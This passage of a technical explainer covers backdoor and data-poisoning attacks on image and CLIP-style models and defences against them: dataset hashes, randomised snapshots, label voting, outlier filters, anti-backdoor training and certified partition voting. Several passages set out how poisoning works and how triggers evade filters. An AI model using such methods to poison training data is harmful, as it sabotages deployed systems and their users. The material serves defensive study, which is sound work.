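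A more sophisticated attacker can fool a model that has no backdoor. Sun and colleagues designed an attack in which a car with a screen on its back drives in front of the victim's car and displays patterns that steer it towards a place the attacker has chosen. A camera tracks how the victim's car responds, and the attacker's system changes the pattern when the car doesn't turn enough. The attack worked on 34 of 39 routes in a simulator, and the researchers also tested it on a small model car.

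Han and colleagues argued that adversarial examples are impractical against lane detectors because the altered objects look strange and may work on one road but fail on another. This is one of the main arguments for taking backdoors seriously, and Sun and colleagues' attack weakens it. Their attack could correct itself, so it kept working as the surroundings changed. However, it needs a car with a large screen to stay in front of the victim for the whole journey. The attacker also needs the victim's model or a similar one to design the patterns, or must rely on patterns made for another model, which may not work.

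A backdoor would let the attacker use something much less conspicuous, such as cones or a sticker. It would affect only vehicles with the poisoned model, and the same trigger could work on all of them, in many places, without anyone following a particular car. This could appeal to someone who wanted to harm one company or disrupt its whole fleet on the same day.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to gain access to the training data or model months ahead, and may not learn whether the backdoor works until they try it on the road. The trigger must work for long enough, at driving speed, to get past tracking, maps and other sensors. For an attacker who wants a single crash, covering a sign is easier and more reliable.

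## Checking the source and integrity of data before training

A model builder can make poisoning harder before training starts by checking that each downloaded image is the one the curator saw and by limiting how much any one outside contributor can add. Many of these checks take little effort, but each stops only some attackers.

### What a hash can prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. With SHA-256, the function that Carlini and colleagues suggest, changing a single pixel gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The curator calculates the code *h* of each image while compiling the list and publishes it next to the image's address. Someone who later receives a file *x*′ from that address keeps it only if

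$$H(x') = h$$

where *H* is the hash function. This defeats split-view poisoning, in which an attacker changes what a listed address serves after the curator has checked it. The buyer of a lapsed domain can still put any picture there, but the download program throws it away.

A check that accepts only exact matches also discards pictures that an honest website owner has resized, cropped or saved in a different format. Carlini and colleagues measured this loss on CC-3M by comparing the images as downloaded in 2018 with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. The check would therefore have discarded 62% of the available pictures. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled about 2,600 images in this dataset, so the check would have removed nearly 700 changed pictures for each one the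 attacker could have altered.

A newer list can also lose pictures quickly. Five months after LAION-400M was released, the researchers counted 175 million altered images, or 43% of the dataset. They found these by comparing embeddings, and a picture whose embedding has changed will almost certainly fail a hash check too. A builder who keeps the first verified copy takes this loss only once.

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was calculated, but not that the file was harmless then. If a picture already carried a trigger, its hash will still match. It therefore matters when the hashes are calculated. COYO-700M's makers spent nearly a year collecting addresses, and an attacker could have bought some of the domains before the list was released. Hashes calculated at release would have matched any images the attacker had swapped in by then, while hashes calculated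 at collection would have exposed the change.

A hash only helps detect changes to the data it covers. LAION once released a version of LAION-5B with hashes of each address and caption, which could not show whether the picture had changed. Hashing only the pictures leaves the captions unprotected. A dishonest maintainer, or an intruder with the same access, could change a caption or replace a picture and its hash together. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of each list's contents, like the logs that browsers use to catch fraudulent website certificates, so that outsiders could notice if some people received a different list.

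### Why a more forgiving hash is easier to fool

A perceptual hash gives similar codes to pictures that look alike, so a resized photo still passes the check. COYO-700M includes such hashes. A hash of this kind would catch a careless swap, such as when a domain speculator served advertisements in place of photos from CC-3M.

However, a perceptual hash has to leave out most of a picture's detail to ignore harmless changes, and an attacker can alter whatever it leaves out. Because the method is public, the attacker can also test an altered picture privately before putting it online. Carlini and colleagues cite studies in which people changed images to fool these hashes, and conclude that switching to them wouldn't meaningfully prevent poisoning. A small sticker added to the original photo might pass without being designed to fool the hash, because the rest of the picture stays the same.

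Curators could instead review the changed pictures. The NSA and its partners advise them to periodically download the data on their lists again and remove or flag anything that has changed. Reviewing the changes by hand would work for a small dataset, but a reviewer who spent five seconds on each of the 1.8 million changed pictures in CC-3M would need 2,500 hours.

### Who publishes hashes now

The table shows the position when Carlini and colleagues last reported it, with LAION-5B's 2024 successor added.

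| Dataset | What the publisher provides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M, LAION-5B | SHA-256 hashes of the images, added after the researchers' warning | Users can leave the check switched off |
| LAION-5B's successor | Hashes of the images, calculated in March 2023 | The same, and earlier changes pass |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes | An attacker can imitate them |
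| FaceScrub, PubFig | Cryptographic hashes | Most download programs ignore them |
| VGG Face | No hashes | Users accept whatever the address serves |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC | No hashes | The same |

The researchers examined the six most popular download programs for each of two datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig. Only one program for each dataset could check the hashes, and the PubFig program did so only if the user ran a separate script. Publishing hashes therefore helped very few of the people who downloaded these datasets.

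### Making snapshots harder to time

Frontrunning poisoning depends on knowing when a scheduled snapshot will copy a page, so that a bad edit gets in before anyone reverses it. One remedy is to copy the pages in random order. If a bad edit lasts for an average time Δ and the copying takes a time *T*, the chance that the copy catches the edit is roughly

$$\frac{\Delta}{T} = \frac{2.5 \text{ hours}}{24 \text{ hours}} \approx 10\%$$

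Carlini and colleagues report that malicious edits to English Wikipedia are reverted after 2.5 hours on average. They conclude that capturing articles for a snapshot in random order over a full day would protect about 90% of them from poisoning.

How much random order would help depends on how many well-timed edits get into the snapshot under the existing order. The estimate of 6.5% is a deliberately cautious minimum, and the real rate may be much higher, since about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. Random order would cut the rate by about two thirds if it is nearer to 32%, but would achieve little if it is close to 6.5%.

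The other remedy is for Wikipedia to make its copy, hold it for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. The researchers estimate that extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Only trusted moderators' changes could count, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete good material.

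Both remedies work less well on pages that few people watch, and random order also protects less if someone uses several accounts to restore the bad edit. Both fail if moderators can't see anything wrong, as when a picture is altered too subtly for a person to notice. Wikimedia acknowledged the problem when the researchers reported it. In May 2025 the NSA and its partners recommended both remedies but still described the snapshots as happening at known times, which suggests that Wikipedia had not made them unpredictable.

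For raw web crawls, where none of these checks is possible, the agencies suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This would stop someone who controls a single lapsed domain, but an attacker could register several cheap domains and publish the same pair on all of them. The rule would also discard legitimate photos that appear on only one site.

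### Checking the people who supply pictures and labels

Hashes don't help when the contributor is the attacker, because the data is already poisoned when it is hashed. Builders can ask several people to label each image. If honest workers rarely make mistakes, a majority vote among three workers per image limits a small group of conspirators to controlling well under 1% of the labels.

Voting fails against clean-label poisoning, in which the labels are correct. Suppose a contractor sends the recycling firm 75 photos of real cardboard boxes, each with the attacker's sticker and slight changes that make the box harder for a model to recognise. The firm shows every photo to five workers, and all 375 answers are "cardboard". The firm therefore has more confidence in these photos than in an unpoisoned photo of a crushed carton that split the workers three to two. Hiring more workers wouldn't help,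 because they would also label the poisoned photos correctly.

A reviewer might catch a backdoor trigger more easily by looking at a contractor's photos side by side and saying what they have in common. A sticker repeated across the photos would then stand out. The reviewer should see the photos at the size the model uses, because an attacker can hide a second image in a photo so that it appears only when the photo is shrunk.

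#### Planted test questions

Many buyers of labels mix in test images whose correct labels they already know, and dismiss workers who mislabel too many of them. This catches careless workers well. If a worker labels 70% of images correctly and must get at least 45 of 50 test images right, the chance of passing is less than one in 1,000.

Sabotage is harder to catch. Suppose a worker labels everything correctly except pictures that contain a blue glove, which are 0.5% of the collection. The chance that 50 randomly chosen test questions include even one glove is

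$$1-(1-0.005)^{50} \approx 22\%$$

and a worker who got only that question wrong would score 98%. The buyer could choose test pictures with a wide range of background objects, but would have to guess which object the saboteur had in mind.

#### Limits on each contributor

A cap on how much each contributor can supply makes an attacker recruit accomplices or open more accounts. It works only if the builder sets it as a number of images, because even a small percentage of a large dataset can be enough for an attack. If the recycling firm let each contributor supply up to 1% of its 50,000 images, one person could supply 500, and the attack needs only 250. With a limit of 25 images, the attacker would need ten accounts, and the firm would have to check that each belonged to a different person.

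Builders can also cap the number of images they accept from each web domain, which is much better at stopping large attacks than small ones. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled about 41,000 images in LAION-400M for about $60 a year. With a cap of 100 images per domain, and domains at $10 a year, the same number would cost roughly $4,100. An attack that needed only 300 images would still cost just $30, provided the domains had suitable captions.

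In face recognition, a builder can also limit the number of photos of each person, as Le Roux and colleagues recommend. This makes it harder to put one false name on thousands of faces that carry the trigger. The limit does little against their other attack, which adds the trigger to photos and shuffles the names, because no single person then needs an unusual number of photos. Limiting the number of photos each contributor can supply addresses both attacks.

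#### Records of who changed what

The NSA and its partners recommend an append-only record, which lets people add entries but not erase them. The original data carries a digital signature, and anyone who changes an item signs the new version. Even a permanently cropped picture gets its own entry. Before each training run, the builder checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the builder stops the run and looks for what changed. An employee who altered labels after the vote would have to sign the change or leave a detectable break in the record.

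Such a record can't show that the first version was free of poisoned data, but it makes a discovered attack much easier to clean up. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe "poison forensics" in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks. This technique traces an attack on a deployed model back to the responsible training examples. If the builder knows who supplied those examples, it can inspect everything else from the same person.

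The record also helps reviewers before they have an attack to trace. Suppose the recycling firm has 100 contributors with 500 images each, and one of them supplied all 250 poisoned images. A reviewer who looks at ten images from each contributor will see about five images with stickers together on one screen. A random sample of 1,000 images would also contain about five, but they would be scattered among 995 others, and the reviewer could more easily take each for an ordinary mistake.

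The checks have to continue after the first version of a model. Vassilev and colleagues describe real poisoning attacks on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. None involved images, but in each case the attackers supplied the poisoned data after release, to a system that kept learning from new submissions.

#### Separate suppliers

A builder who buys images from one firm and labels from another makes the usual dirty-label attack harder, because neither firm controls both. The builder should keep the original images and take back only the labels, so that the labelling firm can't return altered images. An attacker at the labelling firm can still try a label-only attack, and one at the image supplier can still try a clean-label attack.

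Buying different parts of a system from different companies doesn't give the same protection. In face recognition, Le Roux and colleagues found that tampering with one of several networks was enough to defeat some systems. If each of three suppliers had an independent 1% chance of being dishonest, the buyer would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one backdoored network. Using several suppliers helps when one supplier's work limits or checks another's, but otherwise it just increases the number of companies the buyer has to trust.

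### What governments recommend and what the law requires

In May 2025, the NSA, the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance that covers hashes, snapshot timing, signed changes and certificates from suppliers. The guidance is not law, but CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The NSA and its partners concede that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering malicious data out of the largest collections.

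One of the weaker suggestions is to add clean data until it outnumbers a small amount of poison and the model "forgets" the poison. The earlier experiments on CLIP-style models suggest that this helps only when there are very few poisoned images, so a builder who doesn't know how many there are can't rely on it.

The NIST taxonomy is also voluntary and, according to its opening pages, creates no legal requirement or defence. Vassilev and colleagues call designing models that withstand tampering by a supplier "a critical open problem". They also describe poisoning as difficult in practice, whereas the NSA and its partners call split-view and frontrunning poisoning reasonably straightforward. The agencies are right that altering a listed picture is easy, but an attacker must also get enough suitable examples into the training data of a model that someone then deploys.

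Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Their security must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. The article, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, doesn't list hashes, repeated labels or caps, so a company must decide which measures suit the risk.

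This duty does not yet apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and postponed the duty, partly because the technical standards were late. The table shows when it will apply to the systems discussed in earlier sections.

| System | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| Cameras that identify people at a distance | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same, already in use before that date | Only after a significant design change, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 |
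| Face checks that only confirm a claimed identity | Not under the entry for remote identification |
| Cars | Not directly |

The third row covers many of the doors, phones and passport gates that a face recognition backdoor might target. Statewatch's *Annex I*, which reproduces the Act's list of high-risk uses, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

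*Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the EU's vehicle-approval rules among the laws covering products to which most of the Act doesn't apply directly. An amendment, reproduced in DATUREX's *Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, requires the European Commission to take Article 15 and related requirements "into account" when it writes new vehicle rules for AI safety components. Carmakers' duties will depend on those rules.

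The Act may also help buyers get information from their suppliers. The maker of a high-risk system and a company that provides it with a model, service or component must agree in writing what information and technical access the maker will receive. The 2026 amendment made breaches punishable by fines. However, the duty doesn't cover most components published under free, open-source licences, so a builder who downloads a free image encoder may have no right to ask what went into it.

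### Where a small team should start

A team that can't afford every check could take them in this order:

1. Get pretrained models from the original publisher and verify the signature or hash. Small teams often start from such a model, and checking their own pictures won't reveal a backdoor that is already in it.
2. Turn on hash checks for listed images, keep the verified copy, and record who supplied every picture and label. This costs little beyond storage and the lost images, and the later steps depend on it.
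3. Keep the original pictures when sending them out for labelling, and accept only labels in return.
4. Cap each contributor and web domain at a fixed number of images, then look at a few pictures from each contributor together, at the size the model will see.
5. Pay for repeated labels last, because three opinions per image triple the labelling bill. Start with the images for which a wrong label would do the most harm, such as photos labelled with the name of someone who can open every door.

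## Finding poisoned images and training in spite of them

Checking the source of a dataset can't reveal poison that a trusted supplier delivered, or that was already in an image when someone calculated its hash. A builder who holds the images and runs the training can also study what a model learns from them. Most methods for doing this assume that poisoned images look different from clean ones inside the model, or that the model learns them unusually fast. A few leave the poisoned images in the dataset and limit the damage they can do.

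### Grouping images by how the model represents them

A backdoored model can give two images the same answer for different reasons. The recycling firm's model calls a carton "cardboard" because of its colour and edges, but it calls a glass bottle "cardboard" because of the sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked for this difference in the model's last hidden layer, whose outputs serve as the image's embedding. The method has four steps:

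1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run every training image through the model and record its embedding.
3. Take the images with one label, compress their embeddings to a few numbers each, and sort them into two groups of similar images.
4. Decide whether either group is poisoned, then repeat for the next label.

The fourth step is necessary because the sorting program always produces two groups, even from clean data. The quickest test compares their sizes. In experiments with handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the program split clean data into two roughly equal groups, while it separated more than 99% of the poisoned examples from the clean ones. A builder who thinks an attacker supplied at most 10% of a label's images can therefore suspect any group containing less than 10% of them.

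A slower test trains a new model without the suspicious group, then uses it to label those images. Let *l* be the number that get the label they came with, and *p* the number that get the most common other label. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest treating the group as poisoned if *l*/*p* is below 1. Suppose the firm removes its 250 stickered images. The new model was trained without the sticker, so it might label only three of the images "cardboard" and 60 "glass", a ratio of 0.05. If the group had contained oddly shaped cartons instead, the new model would still have labelled most of them "cardboard".

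The builder can also display a suspicious group as a mosaic of small pictures. For the poisoned traffic signs, the mosaic showed stop signs with sticky notes, all labelled as speed limits, so a reviewer could recognise the attack at a glance.

### Scoring outliers

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, ranked the images instead of splitting them into groups. For each label, they calculated the average embedding and found the direction *v* in which the embeddings varied most. Each image *x<sub>i</sub>* then gets an outlier score:

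$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here *R*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the image's embedding and *R̄* is the average embedding for its label. The score is high if the image lies far from the average along direction *v*. The builder removes the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned, and retrains the model from scratch.

The method works if *v* points from the honest images towards the poisoned ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of a label's images, and Δ the difference between the average embeddings of the poisoned and honest images. The poison adds variance of

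$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

in the direction of Δ. If this is large compared with the ordinary variation among images, *v* will point roughly the same way. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate nearly all the poison whenever

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where σ is the most that either group varies in any direction. With 5% of a label's images poisoned, the two averages must be about 11σ apart. With 0.5%, they must be about 35σ apart. The method can succeed with smaller gaps than the proof requires, but a small amount of poison is harder to find because it has less influence on *v*.

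The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to one class of 5,000 images. The table shows five of the tests that used 250 poisoned images.

| Target label | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left, of 250 | Attack success after retraining | Same test on a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
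| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The method missed more poisoned images when the backdoor was less reliable. In the first row it missed 57, but these were too few to recreate the backdoor. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" label, which made the clean images more varied.

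The builder has to train the model twice and guess how many images are poisoned. Because the attacker's target label is unknown, the builder also has to remove images from every label. In these tests, that would mean removing 375 images from each of ten labels, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 discarded images would be clean. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) points out that the builder also can't tell from the scores whether there was an attack.

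The technique is still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

### Images that the model learns too quickly

A trigger is often easier to learn than the real subject of a picture. Li and colleagues tested nine attacks, each time poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10, and tracked the loss during training. For every attack, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and for six of them the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

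This is compatible with the results of Turner and colleagues, who found poisoned images by looking for a high loss. They measured the loss with a classifier trained only on trusted images, so false labels produced a high loss. A model trained on the poisoned images soon learns to predict the false labels, and its loss on those images falls.

Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method from Li and colleagues, has two stages because deleting the images with the lowest loss isn't enough to stop an attack. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and Li and colleagues found that the strongest attacks could succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Training for longer before deleting images doesn't help, because the model eventually reaches a low loss on many clean images too.

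In the first stage, the training program pushes an image's loss back up whenever it falls below 0.5, which usually means the model gives the image's label a probability above 61%. Clean images tend to stay near 0.5, while the model learns poisoned ones so quickly that their loss drops well below it. The program then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.

In the second stage, the program continues to lower the loss on the remaining images but raises it on those it set aside:

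$$L = \underbrace{\text{average loss}}_{\text{remaining images}} - \underbrace{\text{average loss}}_{\text{images set aside}}$$

Making the model unlearn a small set of suspected poisoned images teaches it not to give the target label when the trigger appears. Most of the poisoned images may remain in the dataset, but a small sample can be enough because they all rely on the same link between trigger and label. In the reported experiments, setting aside 1% of the images worked even when half the dataset was poisoned. Across ten attacks, the success rate fell to about the level of random guessing, and accuracy on clean images nearly matched that of a model trained on clean data.

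The method sets aside 1% of the training images and assumes that many more than that are poisoned. This assumption poorly fits the attacks an outsider could most easily carry out. The recycling firm has 250 poisoned images among 50,000. If the firm set aside 1%, or 500 images, at least half would be clean, and the second stage would train the model to misclassify them.

Some attacks also go undetected because the model learns them slowly. Li and colleagues found that the loss fell more slowly with two attacks designed around the model's internal features. The unrelated triggers that Schneider and colleagues planted in ImageNet took about 70 passes to learn, so a method that looks for fast learning in the first few passes would probably miss them.

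#### Dropping the people a face model learns first

Le Roux and colleagues adapted the idea to face recognition. Their defence, Early Identity Pruning, records how often the model recognises each person in the training set. After every 500 batches, it removes all photos of the person the model recognises best. It stops after the tenth removal, at batch 5,000, before the model has finished its first pass through the 5.8 million photos.

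In tests on five networks, the defence removed the poisoned identity each time, and the attack success rate was zero from about batch 3,000. It also removed the photos of nine honest people out of thousands, and the finished models performed about as well as normally trained ones.

Those results are encouraging, but the defence was well suited to the attack, which put a single false name on every face with the trigger. At the researchers' usual poisoning rate of 5%, that name would have about 290,000 photos, and a builder could find it by counting the photos under each name. A poisoning rate of 0.05%, or about 2,900 photos, is a harder case and was still enough to plant a backdoor.

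The attack that shuffles the names on triggered photos would probably get past the defence, because the model would learn no single name unusually fast. An attacker could also use more than ten false names. In the experiments, models trained from scratch learned triggers faster than ordinary faces. But if a builder starts with a model that already recognises faces, many unpoisoned names might score highly from the first batch, leaving the poisoned name with no early lead.

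### Triggers that the filters miss

Wenger and colleagues tested four defences on the face recognition models they had backdoored with real objects: Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Neural Cleanse searches a finished model for a small trigger, and STRIP blends each incoming photo with others to see whether the model's answer changes. In every model, 25% of the training photos were poisoned. The last column shows the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected, and the other columns show the share of triggered photos found.

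| Object worn | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 44% | 43% | 34% | 60% |
| Sunglasses | 41% | 47% | 41% | 10% |
| Outline tattoo | 43% | 54% | 11% | 0% |
| Filled-in tattoo | 44% | 48% | 21% | 0% |
| White tape | 41% | 41% | 39% | 30% |
| Bandana | 45% | 42% | 39% | 0% |

Spectral Signatures detected 40% of the poisoned photos. After the researchers removed the photos it had flagged and retrained the models, the attack success rate fell by less than two percentage points.

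Activation Clustering may have done more harm than good, because it also flagged 58% to 74% of the honest photos. Suppose it flags 66% of the honest photos and 46% of the poisoned ones. If the builder deletes them all, the poisoned share of the remaining data is

$$\frac{0.25\times 0.54}{0.25\times 0.54+0.75\times 0.34} = 35\%$$

so the data would be more heavily poisoned than before.

Wenger and colleagues attribute the failure to the kind of trigger used. A model needs new features to detect a square of random pixels, which is unlike anything in an ordinary photo, but it may already represent real objects such as sunglasses and bandanas. The researchers found correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between the model's internal responses to photos with and without these objects, so the poisoned and clean photos overlapped.

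The size of the attack may also explain why the filters failed. The training set had about 43 ordinary photos of each of the ten volunteers. At a poisoning rate of 25%, the attacker added about 143 photos, all labelled with one person's name, so more than three quarters of the photos under that name were poisoned. Both filters work only if poisoned photos are a minority within their label. When they are the majority, the clean photos look like outliers, and a builder who deletes the smaller group removes the clean photos. The tests show that the filters fail on small, heavily poisoned datasets, but it is less clear how they would handle a few poisoned photos with sunglasses among thousands of photos of each person. A builder could have spotted this attack by noticing that one person had four times as many photos as anyone else.

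Images with faint triggers can also be hard to separate from clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering doesn't separate the two well when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. However, Tran and colleagues found most of the poisoned images in tests that included single-pixel triggers. This may be because their method ranks images along one direction, which doesn't require the images to form two distinct groups.

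Xiang and colleagues tried to reconstruct faint triggers by searching for a small pattern that, when added to images of one class, makes the model label them as another. Subtracting the pattern must also change the model's prediction for many training images that carry the second label. Those images are probably poisoned, because removing the trigger lets the model recognize what they really show. The model should still give a clean image the same label after such a small change. On CIFAR-10, deleting the images found this way and retraining lowered the attack success rate to 4.9% or less. The method is designed for faint patterns added to the whole image or a few pixels. Objects such as sunglasses can't be subtracted from a photo so simply.

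Attackers can also give every image a different trigger. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the classic filters work against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that depend on the image. They note that researchers still lack standard benchmarks covering tasks such as object detection and segmentation as well as classification. They also recommend testing defences against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the poison to avoid it. Without such tests, a high detection rate mostly shows that a filter works against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

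### Captioned pictures from the web

The filters described so far compare images that share a label. In a web dataset nearly every caption is different, so there is no obvious group in which a poisoned image would stand out.

After downloading the pictures, a builder can repeat LAION's check that each one matches its caption. This could catch a photo of a car captioned "apple", but not a photo of an apple with a small sticker on it.

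Another method looks for isolated embeddings. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, the 2025 paper that described the birthday cake picture, found that triggered images had far fewer close neighbours than ordinary ones. Standard outlier detectors could find them where older backdoor filters failed. Screening CC-3M, a dataset of about 3 million images, took 15 minutes on four graphics processors. At that rate, a billion images would take about three and a half days.

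At that scale, even a small rate of false alarms matters. Suppose a dataset of a billion images contains 100,000 poisoned ones (0.01%), and a detector finds 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest images. It flags about 10.1 million images in total, and the share that are really poisoned is

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.0001}{0.95\times 0.0001 + 0.01\times 0.9999} \approx 0.9\%$$

More than 100 honest images are flagged for every poisoned one. Reviewing them all at five seconds each would take about 14,000 hours.

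The builder could delete the flagged images without inspecting them. This would lose 1% of the images, far fewer than an exact hash check can discard. But outlier detectors also tend to flag rare subjects and unusual styles, so the model could become worse at recognising things that were already scarce in the data.

The images that the detector misses are a bigger problem. In this example 5,000 poisoned images remain, far more than the 300 that backdoored a CLIP-style model in the earlier experiment. If a similar number is enough to backdoor a model trained on a billion images, the detector would have to find more than 99.7% of the poisoned images to leave fewer than 300. The false alarms also make it hard to tell whether anyone attacked the dataset, since the detector would flag almost the same number of images in a clean one.

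### Training many models and taking a vote

Filters offer no guarantee against a new kind of attack. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that does offer one, provided the attacker controls few enough examples. The builder divides the training set into *k* separate parts, trains one model on each, and uses the answer that gets the most votes.

The part an image goes to must depend only on the image itself. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values, divide the total by *k*, and use the remainder as the part's number. If the builder instead assigned images to parts in order, one extra image near the start could move all the later ones to different parts.

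The proof is short. Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, so it changes at most one model and one vote. Suppose label A has *n*<sub>A</sub> votes and its closest rival, B, has *n*<sub>B</sub>. At worst, a changed vote moves from A to B and reduces the lead by two. After ρ such changes, the lead is at least

$$n_A - n_B - 2\rho$$

and A still wins as long as this is above zero. The result doesn't depend on what the poisoned images look like or how the attacker made them.

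Suppose the recycling firm trains 50 models, each on a separate part of its data. For a photo of a battery, 35 vote "battery", 12 vote "cardboard" and three vote for other labels. An attacker who added 11 images could switch at most 11 votes from "battery" to "cardboard", so "battery" would still win by at least one vote. A twelfth image could change the answer. If the attacker alters existing images instead, each alteration can affect two models, because the original disappears from one part and the altered version may land in another. The guarantee then covers only five altered images.

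The firm's real attacker has 250 images. To guarantee an answer against that many added images, the firm would need at least 501 models, even if they all agreed, and each would have only about 100 images to learn from. The table shows how quickly accuracy falls as the data is split among more models. The last column gives the number of added or removed images at which half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

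| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Clean accuracy | Guaranteed for half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |

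The defence works well for handwritten digits, which a model can learn from very few examples. On CIFAR-10, however, protecting against nine added images or four altered ones lowers accuracy by more than 20 points from the 92% to 93% that a single model reaches. The finished system also has to run all 50 models on every image, which could be too slow for a moving car.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee covers backdoors as well as poisoning without a trigger, but only if the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. The vote on a photo with a sticker is guaranteed to be the same as if the training data were clean, but that vote may still be wrong if the sticker covers most of the object.

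#### When only the labels are in doubt

A builder who took the photographs and outsourced only the labelling can get a much stronger guarantee. Because the images are trustworthy, all the models can share features learned without labels from the whole collection, and only the labels have to be divided among them. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy and could guarantee half of the test images against 392 changed labels, far fewer than the 1,500 changed in the attack that Dey and Islam reproduced.

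The original proof assumes that a single false label can change a model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change in each part to change that model's vote. Suppose 11 models vote eight to three for "battery". The original rule guarantees that answer against only two changed labels. If changing any one model's vote takes at least 40 false labels, an attacker must alter at least 120 to change the three votes needed, so the answer is safe against 119.

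On CIFAR-10, this method with ten models could guarantee the prediction for the median test image against up to 26.5% more changed labels than the older method could with 1,000 models. The main results are for idealised neural networks with infinitely wide layers, for which the calculation can be exact. They also cover only changed labels, so they do not protect against a contractor who adds stickers to the pictures.

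#### How much better the guarantees could become

Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe voting among models trained on separate parts of the training data as the state of the art in guaranteed protection against general poisoning. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced an extension that gives stronger guarantees by using each part to train several models.

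Much larger gains may be impossible without models that learn from fewer examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes *n* clean examples to learn, a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones, give or take a constant factor. If this is true, the existing voting method is already within a constant factor of the limit, and a cleverer vote would add little. If the recycling firm needs 1,000 images to train a good model, its dataset of 50,000 could tolerate about 50 poisoned images. If a pretrained model reduced the requirement to 100, the dataset could tolerate about 500, but the firm would then have to trust whoever trained that model.

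## Testing, repairing and monitoring a finished model

A firm that buys a trained model usually can't filter the training data or repeat the training. It may have only the model's parameters and a few clean images of its own. It can use these to search the model for a trigger, alter the parameters to try to destroy any backdoor, or check each image the model receives once it is in use.

### Reconstructing the trigger

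To make an honest waste-sorting model call every object "cardboard", someone would have to repaint much of each picture. With a backdoored model, a sticker is enough. Neural Cleanse, a method that Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, looks for this difference. For each label *t*, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to clean images of other things:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

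Here *p* holds the patch's colours, *m* is a mask that sets how strongly the patch covers each pixel, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term is low when the patch works on all *n* images, which are clean, so the buyer doesn't need a poisoned one. The second term penalises large patches, and λ sets how heavily.

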